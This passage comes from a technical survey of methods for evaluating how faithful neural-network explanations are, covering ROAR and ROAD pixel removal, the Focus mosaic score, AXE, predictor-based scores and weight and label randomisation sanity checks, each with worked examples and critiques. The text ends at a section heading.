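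Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found another way to improve a ROAR score without making the explanation more informative. They processed finished heatmaps without using the model or the data. By the data processing inequality, this can't add information about the model, yet it often improved the score. They attribute the effect to ROAR's tendency to give blurry maps better scores, which they found on three image collections.

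The two SmoothGrad variants may have done well partly because, as Hooker and colleagues noticed, they tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered across the image. A retrained network can often make up for a missing pixel from its neighbours, but not for a whole object. The variants may still be more faithful, but their ROAR scores alone aren't enough to establish that.

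### ROAD: replacement values that are hard to detect

Retraining also lets the new network learn from where pixels were removed. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe a network that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation highlights the object, so the evaluator covers that side in grey. A retrained network can then get the right answer from the position of the grey patch. Accuracy stays high, so ROAR gives the good explanation a bad score.

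To see how much this matters, they trained a network to classify photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, using only the outlines of the removed areas. Its input showed which pixels an explanation had selected but none of the photograph's colours. For one version of Integrated Gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full photographs.

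Their remedy is to fill the holes so that a network can't easily tell where they were. They set each removed pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

removed pixel = 1/6 × (sum of the four direct neighbours) + 1/12 × (sum of the four diagonal neighbours) + a little random noise

If the direct neighbours have brightness 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, and the diagonal ones 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, the direct neighbours contribute 0.5 and the diagonal ones 0.2, so the new value is 0.7 before the noise is added. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, their equations have to be solved together. The noise prevents a network from detecting a removed pixel by checking whether it is exactly the average of its neighbours. Rong and colleagues trained a second network to find replaced pixels. It made almost no mistakes when the replacement was a fixed colour, and many more when it was a noisy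 average.

They then compared eight explanation methods in several ways. An evaluator can remove the most important pixels first, hoping for a fast fall in accuracy, or the least important first, hoping for a slow one. With a fixed colour, one method came last among four in the first test and first in the second. The table gives the rank correlations between the orderings of all eight methods, where 1 means identical orderings and 0 means no relationship:

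| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | Noisy averages |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first and least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most important first and least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Rong and colleagues dropped retraining because it hardly changed the rankings once they used noisy averages. They call the resulting evaluation ROAD (remove and debias). Evaluating one method took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 3,903 seconds with ROAR. ROAD also tests the network being explained, which matters more for faithfulness than the time saved.

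ROAD relies on the average of a pixel's neighbours to remove what the pixel contributed, which fails where the image is smooth. If a network recognises aeroplanes partly by the plain blue sky around them, a faithful heatmap highlights the sky. But replacing sky pixels with the average of their neighbours produces more blue sky, so the network's output barely changes and the heatmap scores poorly. Replacing pixels with black causes the same problem in the empty areas of handwritten digit images.

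Rankings can also become more consistent without becoming more accurate. Song and colleagues found that ROAD is associated with blurry maps in the same way as ROAR, and a shared bias can make two rankings agree. Rong and colleagues themselves point out that perfect agreement between the two removal orders may be undesirable, since a method might be especially good at identifying irrelevant pixels.

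### Mosaics and the Focus score

Arias-Duart and colleagues avoid replacing pixels altogether. They arrange four intact photographs in a two-by-two grid. Two belong to a target class, such as "cat", and two belong to other classes. They ask an explanation method why the network would label the mosaic "cat", and measure how much of the explanation falls on the cats:

Focus = positive relevance on the two target images / positive relevance on the whole mosaic

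Relevance means the attribution values, and negative values count as zero in the score. Suppose the two target photographs, both of cats, receive 40 and 32 units of positive relevance, and the two dog photographs receive 5 and 3. The Focus score is 72 / 80 = 0.9. If relevance were spread without regard to the photographs, the score would average 0.5, because the target photographs take up half of the mosaic.

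Each photograph keeps the size the network was trained on, so the mosaic is twice as wide and twice as high as a training image. In early tests, scores tended to be higher when the two cats were next to each other, so Arias-Duart and colleagues place the images at random. With GradCAM and a VGG16 network trained to distinguish cats from dogs, the average Focus over 2,812 mosaics was 0.94, compared with 0.49 for a fully randomised VGG16. In a related test on three networks, randomising only the top layer brought the average down to about 0.5.

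The difference between 0.94 and 0.49 shows that the score depends on what the network has learned, but not that a heatmap of the randomised network was unfaithful. That network had learned nothing about cats, so there is no reason to expect even a perfect explanation of it to favour the cat photographs.

Arias-Duart and colleagues then compared six methods on three network designs and four image collections. The table shows the lowest and highest average scores across the twelve combinations. They tested LIME on only six combinations because it is slow.

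| Method | Lowest average Focus | Highest average Focus |
|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| LRP | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| LIME | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| GradCAM++ | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.50 | 0.58 |

GradCAM had the best score in eight of the twelve combinations. Grad-CAM++ had beaten GradCAM on Average Drop, but its Focus score was lower in all twelve.

#### Evidence in the wrong photograph

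The score depends on the assumption that the evidence for a class lies mostly in images of that class. This is weaker than assuming that the evidence lies on the object. If a network recognises birds by branches, a heatmap that highlights the branches in a bird photograph still gets the full score, as long as the other photographs contain no branches.

But the assumption fails when classes look alike. Arias-Duart and colleagues show a mosaic of peacocks and iguanas in which GradCAM's heatmap for "peacock" highlighted the iguana's head. Iguanas have a round scale on the jaw that resembles the eye-spots on a peacock's feathers. The Focus score was 0.49, compared with 0.82 for a mosaic in which the scale was hardly visible. If the network did treat the scale as evidence for "peacock", the heatmap received a lower score for correctly showing this.

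They search for pairs of classes with low scores and ask a person to look for biases in the network. This is a sensible way to find candidates for further tests. However, they are treating a low score as evidence about the network, whereas when they compare methods they treat it as evidence about the explanation. An evaluator who uses the score to judge the network needs some other reason to trust the explanation method.

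The same ambiguity affects comparisons between networks. Focus generally rose with the network's accuracy. On MIT67, a collection of indoor scenes, LRP scored 0.60 on a VGG16 with 69% accuracy and 0.92 on a ResNet-18 with 76%. LRP may explain the ResNet-18 more faithfully, or the ResNet-18 may be better at telling the scenes apart. This is another case of the blame problem. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) recommends reading the score together with the model's accuracy. Comparing methods on the same network is more informative, but a method that faithfully shows the network's confusions can still score lower than one that leaves them out.

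Fresz and colleagues describe a stricter variant by Rao and others, who give each image in the mosaic its own output section of the network. The section for one image receives no information from the other images, so any relevance assigned to them must be wrong. This removes the assumption about where evidence lies, but it requires building a special network for the test.

#### Negative relevance and empty explanations

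Focus leaves out evidence against a class. Suppose an explanation of "cat" puts +50 and −10 units of relevance on the cat photographs, and +50 and −45 on the dog photographs. Focus uses only the positive relevance, so it is 50 / (50 + 50) = 0.5, the same as for a random map. But the total relevance is +40 on the cats and +5 on the dogs, so the explanation distinguishes them.

Fresz and colleagues extended the score to cover this. They count positive relevance on target images and negative relevance on other images as correct, and all other relevance as incorrect. In the example, 95 of the 155 units are correct, or 61%. They tested four methods that produce negative values. Integrated Gradients still scored close to 0.5 on most of the new measures, so ignoring negative relevance doesn't seem to be the main reason for its poor Focus scores. No method did well on every measure. B-cos, a type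 of network with built-in explanations, had high Focus scores but produced almost no negative relevance, so it did badly on a measure of the share of relevance on other images that was negative.

A nearly useless explanation can also get a perfect Focus score. Fresz and colleagues note that a method could do so by highlighting a single pixel. A method that highlighted every cat photograph in full could also do so. It would identify the right photographs but not show which parts of them the network used.

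Finally, although the photographs are real, a network trained on single photographs was never trained on mosaics of four, which are twice the usual width and height. Arias-Duart and colleagues argue that only the borders between photographs are unfamiliar, because the network's responses within each photograph stay normal. This is plausible for layers that process small regions, but less certain for the final layers, which combine all four photographs into one score.

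### AXE: predicting the model from the features an explanation names

Rawal and colleagues go further and never give the model an artificial input. Their method, AXE, asks whether someone who knew only the features that an explanation ranks highest could predict the model's output for real cases. They base it on model relativism, which makes an explanation's grade depend on the model, and on two other principles:

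- Local contextualisation: an evaluation should allow the best explanation to differ from one input to another.
- On-manifold evaluation: a change in the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs should not change the grade of an explanation for a realistic one. (The manifold is the region that real data occupy.)

AXE requires a table of data, the model's prediction for every row, and an explanation for every row. For each row, the evaluator:

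1. picks the n features with the largest attributions, ignoring their signs;
2. finds the k rows that are most similar on those features alone;
3. predicts the model's output for the row from the model's outputs for those neighbours;
4. checks this against the model's actual output.

The score is the proportion of correct predictions. An evaluator who doesn't want to choose n can repeat the procedure for every possible n and combine the results.

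Rawal and colleagues illustrate the measure with a model that has two inputs and predicts 1 whenever the first is above zero. The data form four clusters, centred on the points where each input is 2 or −2. An explanation that names the first input scores about 1, because rows with a similar first input get the same prediction. One that names the second input scores about 0.5, because rows with a similar second input come equally from both sides of the boundary. They compare the measure with PGI, which is how much the output changes when the evaluator slightly disturbs the features the explanation ranks highest. For a point at (2, 2), PGI is zero for both explanations until the disturbance is big enough to cross the boundary, and by then many of the disturbed points fall outside the clusters.

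For the diabetes prediction on which four methods disagreed, AXE gave 1.0 to SHAP, 0.8 to Integrated Gradients, 0.6 to LIME and 0.4 to the gradient. These scores give some reason to prefer one explanation, where there was none before. But because step 1 ignores signs, the scores don't show whether body mass index pushed the prediction towards diabetes or away from it, which is what SHAP and Integrated Gradients disagreed about. Reversing every sign in SHAP's explanation would leave its score at 1.0.

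#### The fairwashing test

Fairwashing means making a discriminatory model look fair. Rawal and colleagues used an attack that Slack and others published in 2019. The attacker builds a model that decides by race or sex when the input looks real, and by a harmless "foil" feature when it looks artificial. LIME and SHAP query the model with artificial inputs, so they report the foil.

The test covered ten combinations of data and model, drawn from one data set on lending and two on criminal justice. Rawal and colleagues wrote competing explanations by hand, some naming the protected feature as most important and others naming a foil. A good evaluation should give higher scores to the explanations that name the protected feature. AXE did so in all ten cases, with scores of 0.96 to 1.00 for the protected feature and 0.68 to 0.77 for the foils. PGI failed in three cases. PGU, which disturbs the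 unimportant features and gives better scores when the prediction changes little, failed in seven.

This is good evidence that a model can't distort AXE's results by behaving differently on artificial inputs. It is also an easy case, because each model's decisions on real data depended on a single feature, and knowing that feature was enough to predict them.

#### A correlated feature that the model ignores

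A harder test involves a feature that the model ignores but that is correlated with one it uses. Suppose a lender's model rejects applicants only if they have both late payments and high credit use. Of 100 applicants, 25 have both, 25 have only late payments, 25 have only high credit use, and 25 have neither. The table also has a column, which the model ignores, for whether another lender turned the applicant down. That lender happened to use the same rule, so the column is "yes" for exactly the 25 applicants the model rejects.

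| Feature named as most important | Does the model use it? | AXE score (n = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | Yes | About 0.75 |
| High credit use | Yes | About 0.75 |
| Turned down by another lender | No | 1.0 |

For the 50 applicants without late payments, every neighbour was accepted, so the prediction is right. For the 50 with late payments, half of the possible neighbours were rejected, so the prediction is right about half the time. The other lender's decision separates accepted from rejected applicants perfectly. AXE therefore gives the highest score to the false explanation, which names a feature the model didn't use. If explanations could name two features, the faithful one would also score 1.0, but it would only tie with the false one.

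The fairwashing results hint at the same effect. In the Communities and Crime data, explanations that named neither the protected feature nor a foil scored 0.78 to 0.79, slightly above the foils. The models ignored both the foils and these other features on real inputs, so the other features probably scored higher because some of them are correlated with race. An attacker could narrow the gap between the true and false explanations by choosing a foil closely correlated with race, and a foil that was a perfect substitute for race would eliminate it.

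In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) apply AXE to Rashomon sets, which are groups of models that make similar predictions. They report the same fairwashing results and argue that explanations should reveal when such models work differently inside. But AXE uses only a model's predictions. If one model uses late payments and credit use, another uses the other lender's decision, and both reject the same 25 people, AXE gives any explanation the same score for both models. AXE can help distinguish models in a Rashomon set only where their predictions differ.

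### Scoring the predictor that an explanation induces

AXE uses an explanation only to choose features. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) also use the sizes and signs of the effects in the explanation. They turn each explanation into a predictor and measure how well it reproduces the model's output on rows that the explanation method was not given.

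For SHAP, they start with the attributions for many training rows. They sort the rows by one feature, such as income, divide them into 20 groups and average that feature's attribution in each group. Joining the averages gives a curve showing how much each level of income adds to the output. They do this for every feature. To predict the output for a new row, they read one value off each curve and add them to a constant. They adjust only the constant, because a flexible model trained on the explanation might find patterns that the explanation didn't contain.

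The score is R², which is 1 if the predictor matches the model exactly, 0 if it does no better than always predicting the average output, and negative if it does worse. Besides SHAP and LIME, they tested two methods that produce curves directly. A partial dependence plot (PDP) shows the model's average output when every row is given the same value of one feature. Accumulated local effects (ALE) adds up the effects of small changes, each measured on rows that already have similar values, which avoids unlikely combinations. The table shows averages over 13 real data sets and four kinds of model:

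| Explanation | R² | R² after shuffling the values along each curve |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 |
| ALE | 0.713 | −0.741 |
| PDP | 0.702 | −0.654 |
| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 |

The second column shows that the score depends on the content of the explanation, which isn't guaranteed for every way of building a predictor. Selbæk and Hammer warn against predicting a new row by averaging the total SHAP values of similar rows. A row's SHAP values always add up to the model's output minus its average output, however that total is divided among the features, so an invented explanation with the same total could score as well as the real one.

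LIME's low score was mostly due to scale. When Selbæk and Hammer allowed one multiplier per feature, LIME's score rose to 0.762, while SHAP's rose only to 0.823. They also tested a control that used no explanations, averaging the model's own outputs in each group instead of the attributions. With multipliers, the control reached 0.781, which is above LIME, below PDP and ALE, and only 0.042 below SHAP. Most of the score could therefore be achieved without an explanation method.

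The ranking also depends on the data. Selbæk and Hammer proved that if the features are independent, adding up PDP curves gives the best possible predictor of this additive kind. SHAP was slightly behind PDP on all five artificial data sets with independent features, by 0.005 on average. On the 13 real data sets, where features are related, SHAP was ahead by 0.096. SHAP's lead therefore reflects how it performs on related features, and may not carry over to a different data set.

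Adding up separate curves also assumes that each feature has an effect of its own. Suppose a model's output is a × b, where a and b are independent and average zero. SHAP divides the output equally, giving each feature ab/2. For any value of a, these attributions average zero over the values of b, and the same is true with a and b swapped, so both curves are flat and R² is 0. Each row's attributions are correct by SHAP's definition, but averaging cancels them out. Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that an explanation can't score higher on their measure for conveying interactions. On AXE it can, when n is at least 2, because AXE finds rows that are similar on both features.

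The score has the same difficulty as AXE with correlated features. Suppose a model's output is simply column a, and column b is an exact copy that the model ignores:

| Share of the effect given to a | Share given to b | R² |
|---|---|---|
| All | None | 1 |
| None | All | 1 |
| Half | Half | 1 |
| All | All | 0 |

The score detects the double counting in the last row, which AXE would miss. But it can't distinguish the faithful explanation in the first row from the false one in the second. As with the duplicated income column, outputs on real data can't show which copy the model uses. To find out, someone has to either examine the model's weights or change one copy without the other, which creates an applicant unlike any in the data.

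## Noise in the weights and the training labels

Instead of disturbing the input, evaluators can disturb the model's weights and check whether the explanation changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced two randomisation tests based on this idea. One scrambles the weights, and the other scrambles the training labels. (A saliency map is a heatmap of feature importance.)

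Their premise is that if an explanation stays the same after someone destroys what a model has learned, it can't be an explanation of what the model has learned. They illustrate this with a linear model that has two weights:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The gradient for this model is (w₁, w₂), so new weights always mean a new explanation. Other methods depend on the weights less directly. Suppose the trained weights are 3 and 1, an evaluator replaces them with 0.4 and −0.5, and the input is (1, 10):

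| Explanation | Trained weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, 1) | (0.4, −0.5) |
| Gradient times input | (3, 10) | (0.4, −5) |
| The input itself | (1, 10) | (1, 10) |

The gradient is larger for the first feature before the change and larger in absolute value for the second feature afterwards. A method that returned the input unchanged would give the same answer for both models, so it would fail. Gradient times input falls between these two cases. The second feature's importance changes from positive to negative, but its absolute value is by far the larger both times, so anyone who ignored signs would see little difference.

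### Randomising the weights

Adebayo and colleagues tested Inception v3, an image network trained on ImageNet, and smaller networks trained on MNIST digits and on Fashion MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes. Their main procedure, cascading randomisation, works from the top of the network to the bottom:

1. Explain the trained network's output for a set of images.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random values, and explain the output for the same images again.
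3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights remain. Inception v3 took 17 steps, one for each block of layers.
4. After each step, measure how similar the new explanation is to the original.

After the first step of a cascade, the effect of randomising each layer is mixed up with the effect of having randomised the layers above it. To separate these effects, Adebayo and colleagues also randomised one layer at a time and left the others as trained. This gave much the same results as the cascade.

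They compared explanations using four measures:

- Rank correlation without signs: the Spearman correlation between the two orderings of the pixels, after taking absolute values.
- Rank correlation with signs: the same correlation, with negative importance ranked below positive importance.
- SSIM (structural similarity index): a comparison of the two maps as pictures, one small window at a time.
- HOG correlation: the correlation between the directions of the edges in the two maps. (HOG stands for histogram of gradients.)

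To find out what a low score looks like, they compared heatmaps with random noise, and random noise maps with each other. All the scores were within 0.005 of zero except one, a HOG correlation of 0.078 between two noise maps. High similarity therefore doesn't arise by chance, but noise is a weak baseline, because two heatmaps of the same bird photograph can resemble each other by following its outlines, even if the networks have nothing in common.

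The results differed sharply between methods:

| Method | Effect of randomising the weights | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The map changes | Pass |
| GradCAM | The map changes | Pass |
| Guided Backpropagation | Almost no change | Fail |
| Guided GradCAM (GradCAM multiplied by Guided Backpropagation) | Almost no change | Fail |
| Integrated Gradients and gradient times input | The signs change, but the visible pattern largely remains | Depends on the measure |

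Adebayo and colleagues also used Guided Backpropagation on a network trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones. The heatmap for the trained network was virtually indistinguishable from the one for a network with completely random weights, so a doctor or engineer looking for mistakes in the trained network would have learned nothing about it from the heatmap. This result fits a theoretical analysis by Nie and others from the same year, which found that Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image.

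GradCAM's pass is less clear. On Inception v3, GradCAM and the two methods that failed had the three highest SSIM scores. GradCAM's score may be high because its maps are coarse and smooth, so small windows of two different maps still look alike. Adebayo and colleagues set no threshold for how much a map must change, and someone who used only SSIM could have reached a different verdict.

Whether a method passes can also depend on the network. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, ran both tests on networks that locate and label the objects in a picture. On EfficientDet-D0, the map from Guided Backpropagation turned into noise as they randomised the weights. Guided Backpropagation differs from the plain gradient only at ReLUs, units that turn negative values into zero, and EfficientDet-D0 has none, so the two methods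 are identical there. On Faster R-CNN, maps from Guided Backpropagation showed a checkerboard pattern after randomisation, and the SSIM stayed relatively high.

Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the network matters more than the explanation method. This general conclusion is tentative because they used only 15 images and judged many of the changes by eye. But the point about ReLUs follows from how Guided Backpropagation works. The original failure applies to Guided Backpropagation on networks with ReLUs, so an evaluator with a different kind of network has to run the test again.

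### Retraining on permuted labels

A network with random weights is an extreme comparison because it has learned nothing. The label test uses a network that has learned a great deal, but nothing useful. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 8, and trained a new network of the same design until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. Since the labels were now unrelated to the images, the network could reach this accuracy only by memorising the images. It did no better than guessing on new images.

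One test compares explanations of two networks' outputs for the same test images, where one network was trained on correct labels and the other on random labels. If an explanation is the same for both networks, it can't describe the relationship between images and their correct labels, because only one network learned that relationship. For example, one network might be trained on CT scans with their real diagnoses and the other on the same scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If both networks give the same explanation for a scan, it doesn't show why the scan supports the diagnosis.

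The results on MNIST and Fashion MNIST largely matched those for the weights. The gradient and SmoothGrad changed substantially, and GradCAM's maps became more disconnected. Guided Backpropagation changed visibly this time, but for the network trained on random labels it still gave positive importance to most of the digit, which looks like a sensible explanation. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input changed mainly in their signs, and the shape of the digit remained clear. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could easily mistake these maps for legitimate explanations.

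Padmanabhan and colleagues ran the label test on a network that finds rubbish in sonar images. They gave the objects random labels and added noise to the positions of the boxes around them. All of their methods passed, including Guided Backpropagation. But for many objects, the maps differed only in intensity and texture, so a stricter evaluator might have failed some of the methods.

### The comparison with an edge detector

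An edge detector is a standard image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no network or training data, so neither randomisation test can affect its output. Adebayo and colleagues compared edge maps with heatmaps for Inception v3 and found them strikingly similar. The closest matches came from Guided Backpropagation and its variants, whose heatmaps had hardly changed in the tests. When they blanked out everything in an image except its edges, the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM looked much the same.

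To explain why a heatmap might show edges even when a network has learned nothing, they analysed a network with a single random filter. The filter slides over the image and calculates a weighted sum at each position. A ReLU turns negative sums into zero, and the network's output is the total of what remains. They used a square filter of 3 by 3 pixels, but a single row of pixels is enough to show the effect. Suppose the filter's weights are (1, −3, 1), and the row has a dark part on the left and a bright part on the right:

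| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Filter's sum | −1 | −1 | 3 | −9 | −5 | −5 |
| Gradient | 0 | 1 | −3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

(For the sums at both ends, we assume that the row continues with the same brightness.) Only the sum at pixel 3 is positive, so only it contributes to the output. The gradient is therefore zero except at the three pixels in this sum, which are around the edge. Another random filter would give different numbers, but in any area of uniform brightness, the ReLUs are either all on or all off, so the gradient is constant there and can vary only near an edge.

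This shows that a heatmap can trace the outline of a bird because of how convolutional networks are built, even without training. A heatmap full of edges may still be correct, since a trained network may well rely on edges. The evidence against Guided Backpropagation is that its map stayed the same when the weights changed, and its resemblance to an edge map suggests why.

Adebayo and colleagues add that a method whose explanations are unaffected by the weights may still provide some information about the network's design. They would use such a method only for tasks where knowing the design is enough.

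### The dispute over signs and black pixels

Before the mixed verdict on Integrated Gradients, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues had reported in a 2018 workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, that networks with random weights produce explanations similar to those of trained networks, both visually and in rank correlation. They suspected that the explanations mostly reflected simple features, such as edges, which the lower layers can detect even with random weights. As support, they cited an experiment in which a classifier using an untrained network's features misclassified only 2% of MNIST digits.

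Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note About*, defended Integrated Gradients, a method they had helped invent. They argued that the similarity came from two choices in how the workshop paper compared the maps.

The first choice was to take absolute values, which treats a pixel that counts strongly for "8" the same as one that counts strongly against it. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the rank correlation between the original and randomised maps fell to 0.

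The other choice was to include pixels that receive zero importance from every network. Integrated Gradients multiplies by the difference between the image and the baseline, so a black baseline gives every black pixel zero importance, whatever the weights are. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black.

A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose an image has ten pixels, of which eight are black and receive zero importance in both maps. The other two receive importances of 1 and 2 in the original map, and 2 and 1 in the randomised map. The two maps disagree completely about which pixel matters more:

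1. In each map, the eight zeros share the average of ranks 1 to 8, which is 4.5. The other two pixels have ranks 9 and 10 in the original map, and 10 and 9 in the randomised one.
2. The average rank is 5.5, so each zero is 1 below average and the other two pixels are 3.5 and 4.5 above it.
3. The products of the paired differences add up to 8 × 1 + 2 × (3.5 × 4.5) = 39.5.
4. The squared differences within each map add up to 8 × 1 + 3.5² + 4.5² = 40.5.
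5. The rank correlation is 39.5 / 40.5 = 0.975.

The correlation over the two pixels that matter is −1. The value of 0.975 shows only that both maps rank the black pixels last. On a full-sized image with 80% black pixels, two maps with unrelated values on the other pixels would have a correlation of about 0.98. This explains the values near 1 in the workshop paper's results for Integrated Gradients on MNIST.

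The two choices reinforce each other. Suppose the importances in the example had been 1 and −2 in the original map, and −2 and 1 in the randomised one. If the signs are kept, the zeros rank between the negative and positive pixels, where they don't affect the result, and the correlation over all ten pixels is −1. Taking absolute values moves the zeros to the bottom of the ranking and brings the correlation back up to 0.975.

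Sundararajan and Taly then left out the black pixels but continued to take absolute values. Averaged over 50 digits, the correlation dropped sharply when they randomised the output layer, but it levelled off at about 0.4 instead of falling to zero. They traced this to the multiplication by the input. With random weights, Integrated Gradients amounts to the image multiplied by random numbers. Two such maps tend to give bright pixels larger values than dim ones, so they correlate even when the random numbers are unrelated. Sundararajan and Taly simulated such pairs and found an average correlation of 0.424, close to the experimental result.

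They also objected to the way heatmaps display the numbers. When they showed positive and negative importance separately, parts of the "8" switched from one to the other as they randomised the network. Rescaling each map to the same range of brightness also hides that the total importance fell towards zero as they randomised the weights, along with the network's score for the original label. They claimed only that the workshop paper hadn't shown Integrated Gradients to be untrustworthy, not that the method is trustworthy.

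*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which replaced the workshop paper, reports rank correlations with and without signs. For Integrated Gradients on Inception v3, the correlation with signs fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, while the unsigned correlation, SSIM and HOG correlation still showed a resemblance to the original map. Adebayo and colleagues take this as a warning against judging explanations by eye. They don't describe a correction for shared black pixels, so their unsigned results for MNIST are probably still too high.

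Both sides have a point. The numbers from Integrated Gradients do depend on the weights, but someone who looks at an unsigned heatmap may be unable to tell a trained network from a random one. Which result is more relevant depends on how people will use the explanation. A lender choosing reasons for a denial needs to know which factors counted against the applicant, so the signed result is more relevant. The unsigned result is more relevant for a radiologist who sees only bright and dark areas.

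### The tests in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now mostly treat the tests as a minimum requirement and have extended them beyond image classifiers, including to language models. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes both tests as necessary but not sufficient. *GeoXplain* (2026) treats its results for the weather model Aurora the same way. When each of five sets of random weights replaced all of Aurora's trained weights, the maps from Integrated Gradients and RISE became almost constant. However, the random weights may also have made Aurora's output nearly insensitive to its input, in which case many methods would produce a flat map.

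Recent evaluations mostly scramble weights rather than labels, probably because the label test requires training another network. They differ more in how they measure similarity, and some old problems have returned. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) uses the cascading test to support a new type of image network with built-in heatmaps. The unsigned correlations between the original and randomised maps fell below 0.5 and levelled off. Jeanneret and colleagues interpret these low values as evidence that the highlighted regions are what the network really sees. But Sundararajan and Taly's plateau shows that a correlation of about 0.4 can come from the image alone. We can't tell how much of the remaining similarity is a problem without knowing the equivalent level for the new network. Even a correlation of zero would show only that the maps depend on the weights,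 not that they highlight the right regions.

Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026), in *GNN-VIEW*, measured that level directly. They explained a weather model's forecasts during Hurricane Laura, randomised all its weights at once, and repeated this with five sets of random weights. They then compared:

- the trained model's explanation with those of the randomised models;
- the randomised models' explanations with each other;
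- the explanations of both kinds of model with the input itself.

If an explanation method ignored the weights, the trained model's explanation would be as similar to a randomised model's as two randomised models' explanations are to each other. With Integrated Gradients, the trained model's explanation was always less similar than this, so training did affect it. The maps also had almost no correlation with the spatial pattern of the input, although the ranking of weather variables partly followed the size of their values. Lucatelli and colleagues found similar results for 50 random forecasts and for the 50 with the largest errors. They used Pearson correlation because most attributions were almost zero, which would have inflated a rank correlation, as black pixels do in MNIST.

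Cosine similarity can also be misleading. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested a network for medical images that produces its own heatmaps. After full randomisation, the cosine similarity between the old and new maps was still 0.963, where 1 means that two maps are proportional to each other. But their rank correlation was negative, and the tenths of the image that the two maps marked as most important overlapped by 10.9%, close to the 10% expected by chance. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps with only positive values. For example, the maps (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10) rank their pixels in opposite orders but have a cosine similarity of 0.99.

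*qZACH-ViT* also compared the built-in heatmaps with other methods. Gradient Attention Rollout, which traces importance through the network's attention layers, had the best deletion and insertion scores. But its maps from before and after randomisation had a cosine similarity of almost 1, although their rankings changed. *qZACH-ViT* therefore treats the good scores with caution, which is sensible because deletion and insertion compare explanations of one network and can't show whether a method would give much the same map for a different one.

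Some researchers have changed what they randomise. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) scrambled only the last three fully connected layers of VGG16 and treated lower similarity as better, which turns a pass-or-fail test into a ranking. It uses the results as one diagnostic among several, because later critics have argued that such tests have serious shortcomings. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomised ten layers chosen at random, and separately shuffled the pixels of the test images to see whether the explanations changed. The shuffling test is much weaker evidence of faithfulness, because an edge detector would also give a different result for a shuffled image, even though it doesn't use the network.

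*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) examined why some maps change little under randomisation. Methods such as LRP pass importance to each pixel along a huge number of routes through the network. The researchers measured how much these routes changed, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (none in common). In a cascading test on three image networks, the routes began to change when the first layer was randomised and soon differed from the originals about as much as those of a fully random network. But on one network, ViT-B/16, the map from a version of LRP still had an unsigned rank correlation of 0.454 with the original map.

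That version of LRP clearly uses the weights, but much of the difference disappears when it reduces the routes to one number per pixel. *Playing the Network Backward* still counts the little-changed heatmap as a failure. This seems right for anyone who relies on the heatmap, because they can't see the changes in the routes.

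## When a faithful explanation should survive randomisation

Evaluators who count a heatmap as a failure because it changes little when the network's weights are scrambled assume that a faithful one would have changed more. Those who rank methods by how much their heatmaps change also assume that more change is always better. But a network with scrambled weights may still have a lot in common with the original, and a heatmap can change for reasons unrelated to the weights.

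### Two tests that disagree

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, compared the cascading randomisation test with a version of pixel flipping, using three ImageNet networks and 1,000 images. For the randomisation test, they measured similarity with SSIM. For the other test, they took the 30 squares of each image that a heatmap marked as most important, replaced them one by one with the same squares from a blurred copy, and recorded how far the network's confidence fell. The two tests favoured different methods:

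| Methods | Change in the heatmap after randomisation | Fall in confidence after blurring |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Large (good) | Small (bad) |
| Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP | Small (bad) | Large (good) |

This surprised Binder and colleagues, because both tests add randomness to something that should influence the explanation, either the image or the network. They acknowledge that blurring produces unusual images and that a different replacement would give different results. But they point out that it at least tests the trained network, while scrambling produces a network that nobody would use. (Binder and most of the team had also helped to develop LRP, one of the methods that did badly under randomisation.)

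Blurring may favour Guided Backpropagation, though. Blurring changes edges a lot but leaves smooth areas almost as they were. Guided Backpropagation highlights edges, so it tends to pick the squares where blurring changes the image most, whether or not the network relied on them. A comparison with an edge detector would have shown how much this matters, but Binder and colleagues didn't include one.

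### Noise makes heatmaps look more sensitive

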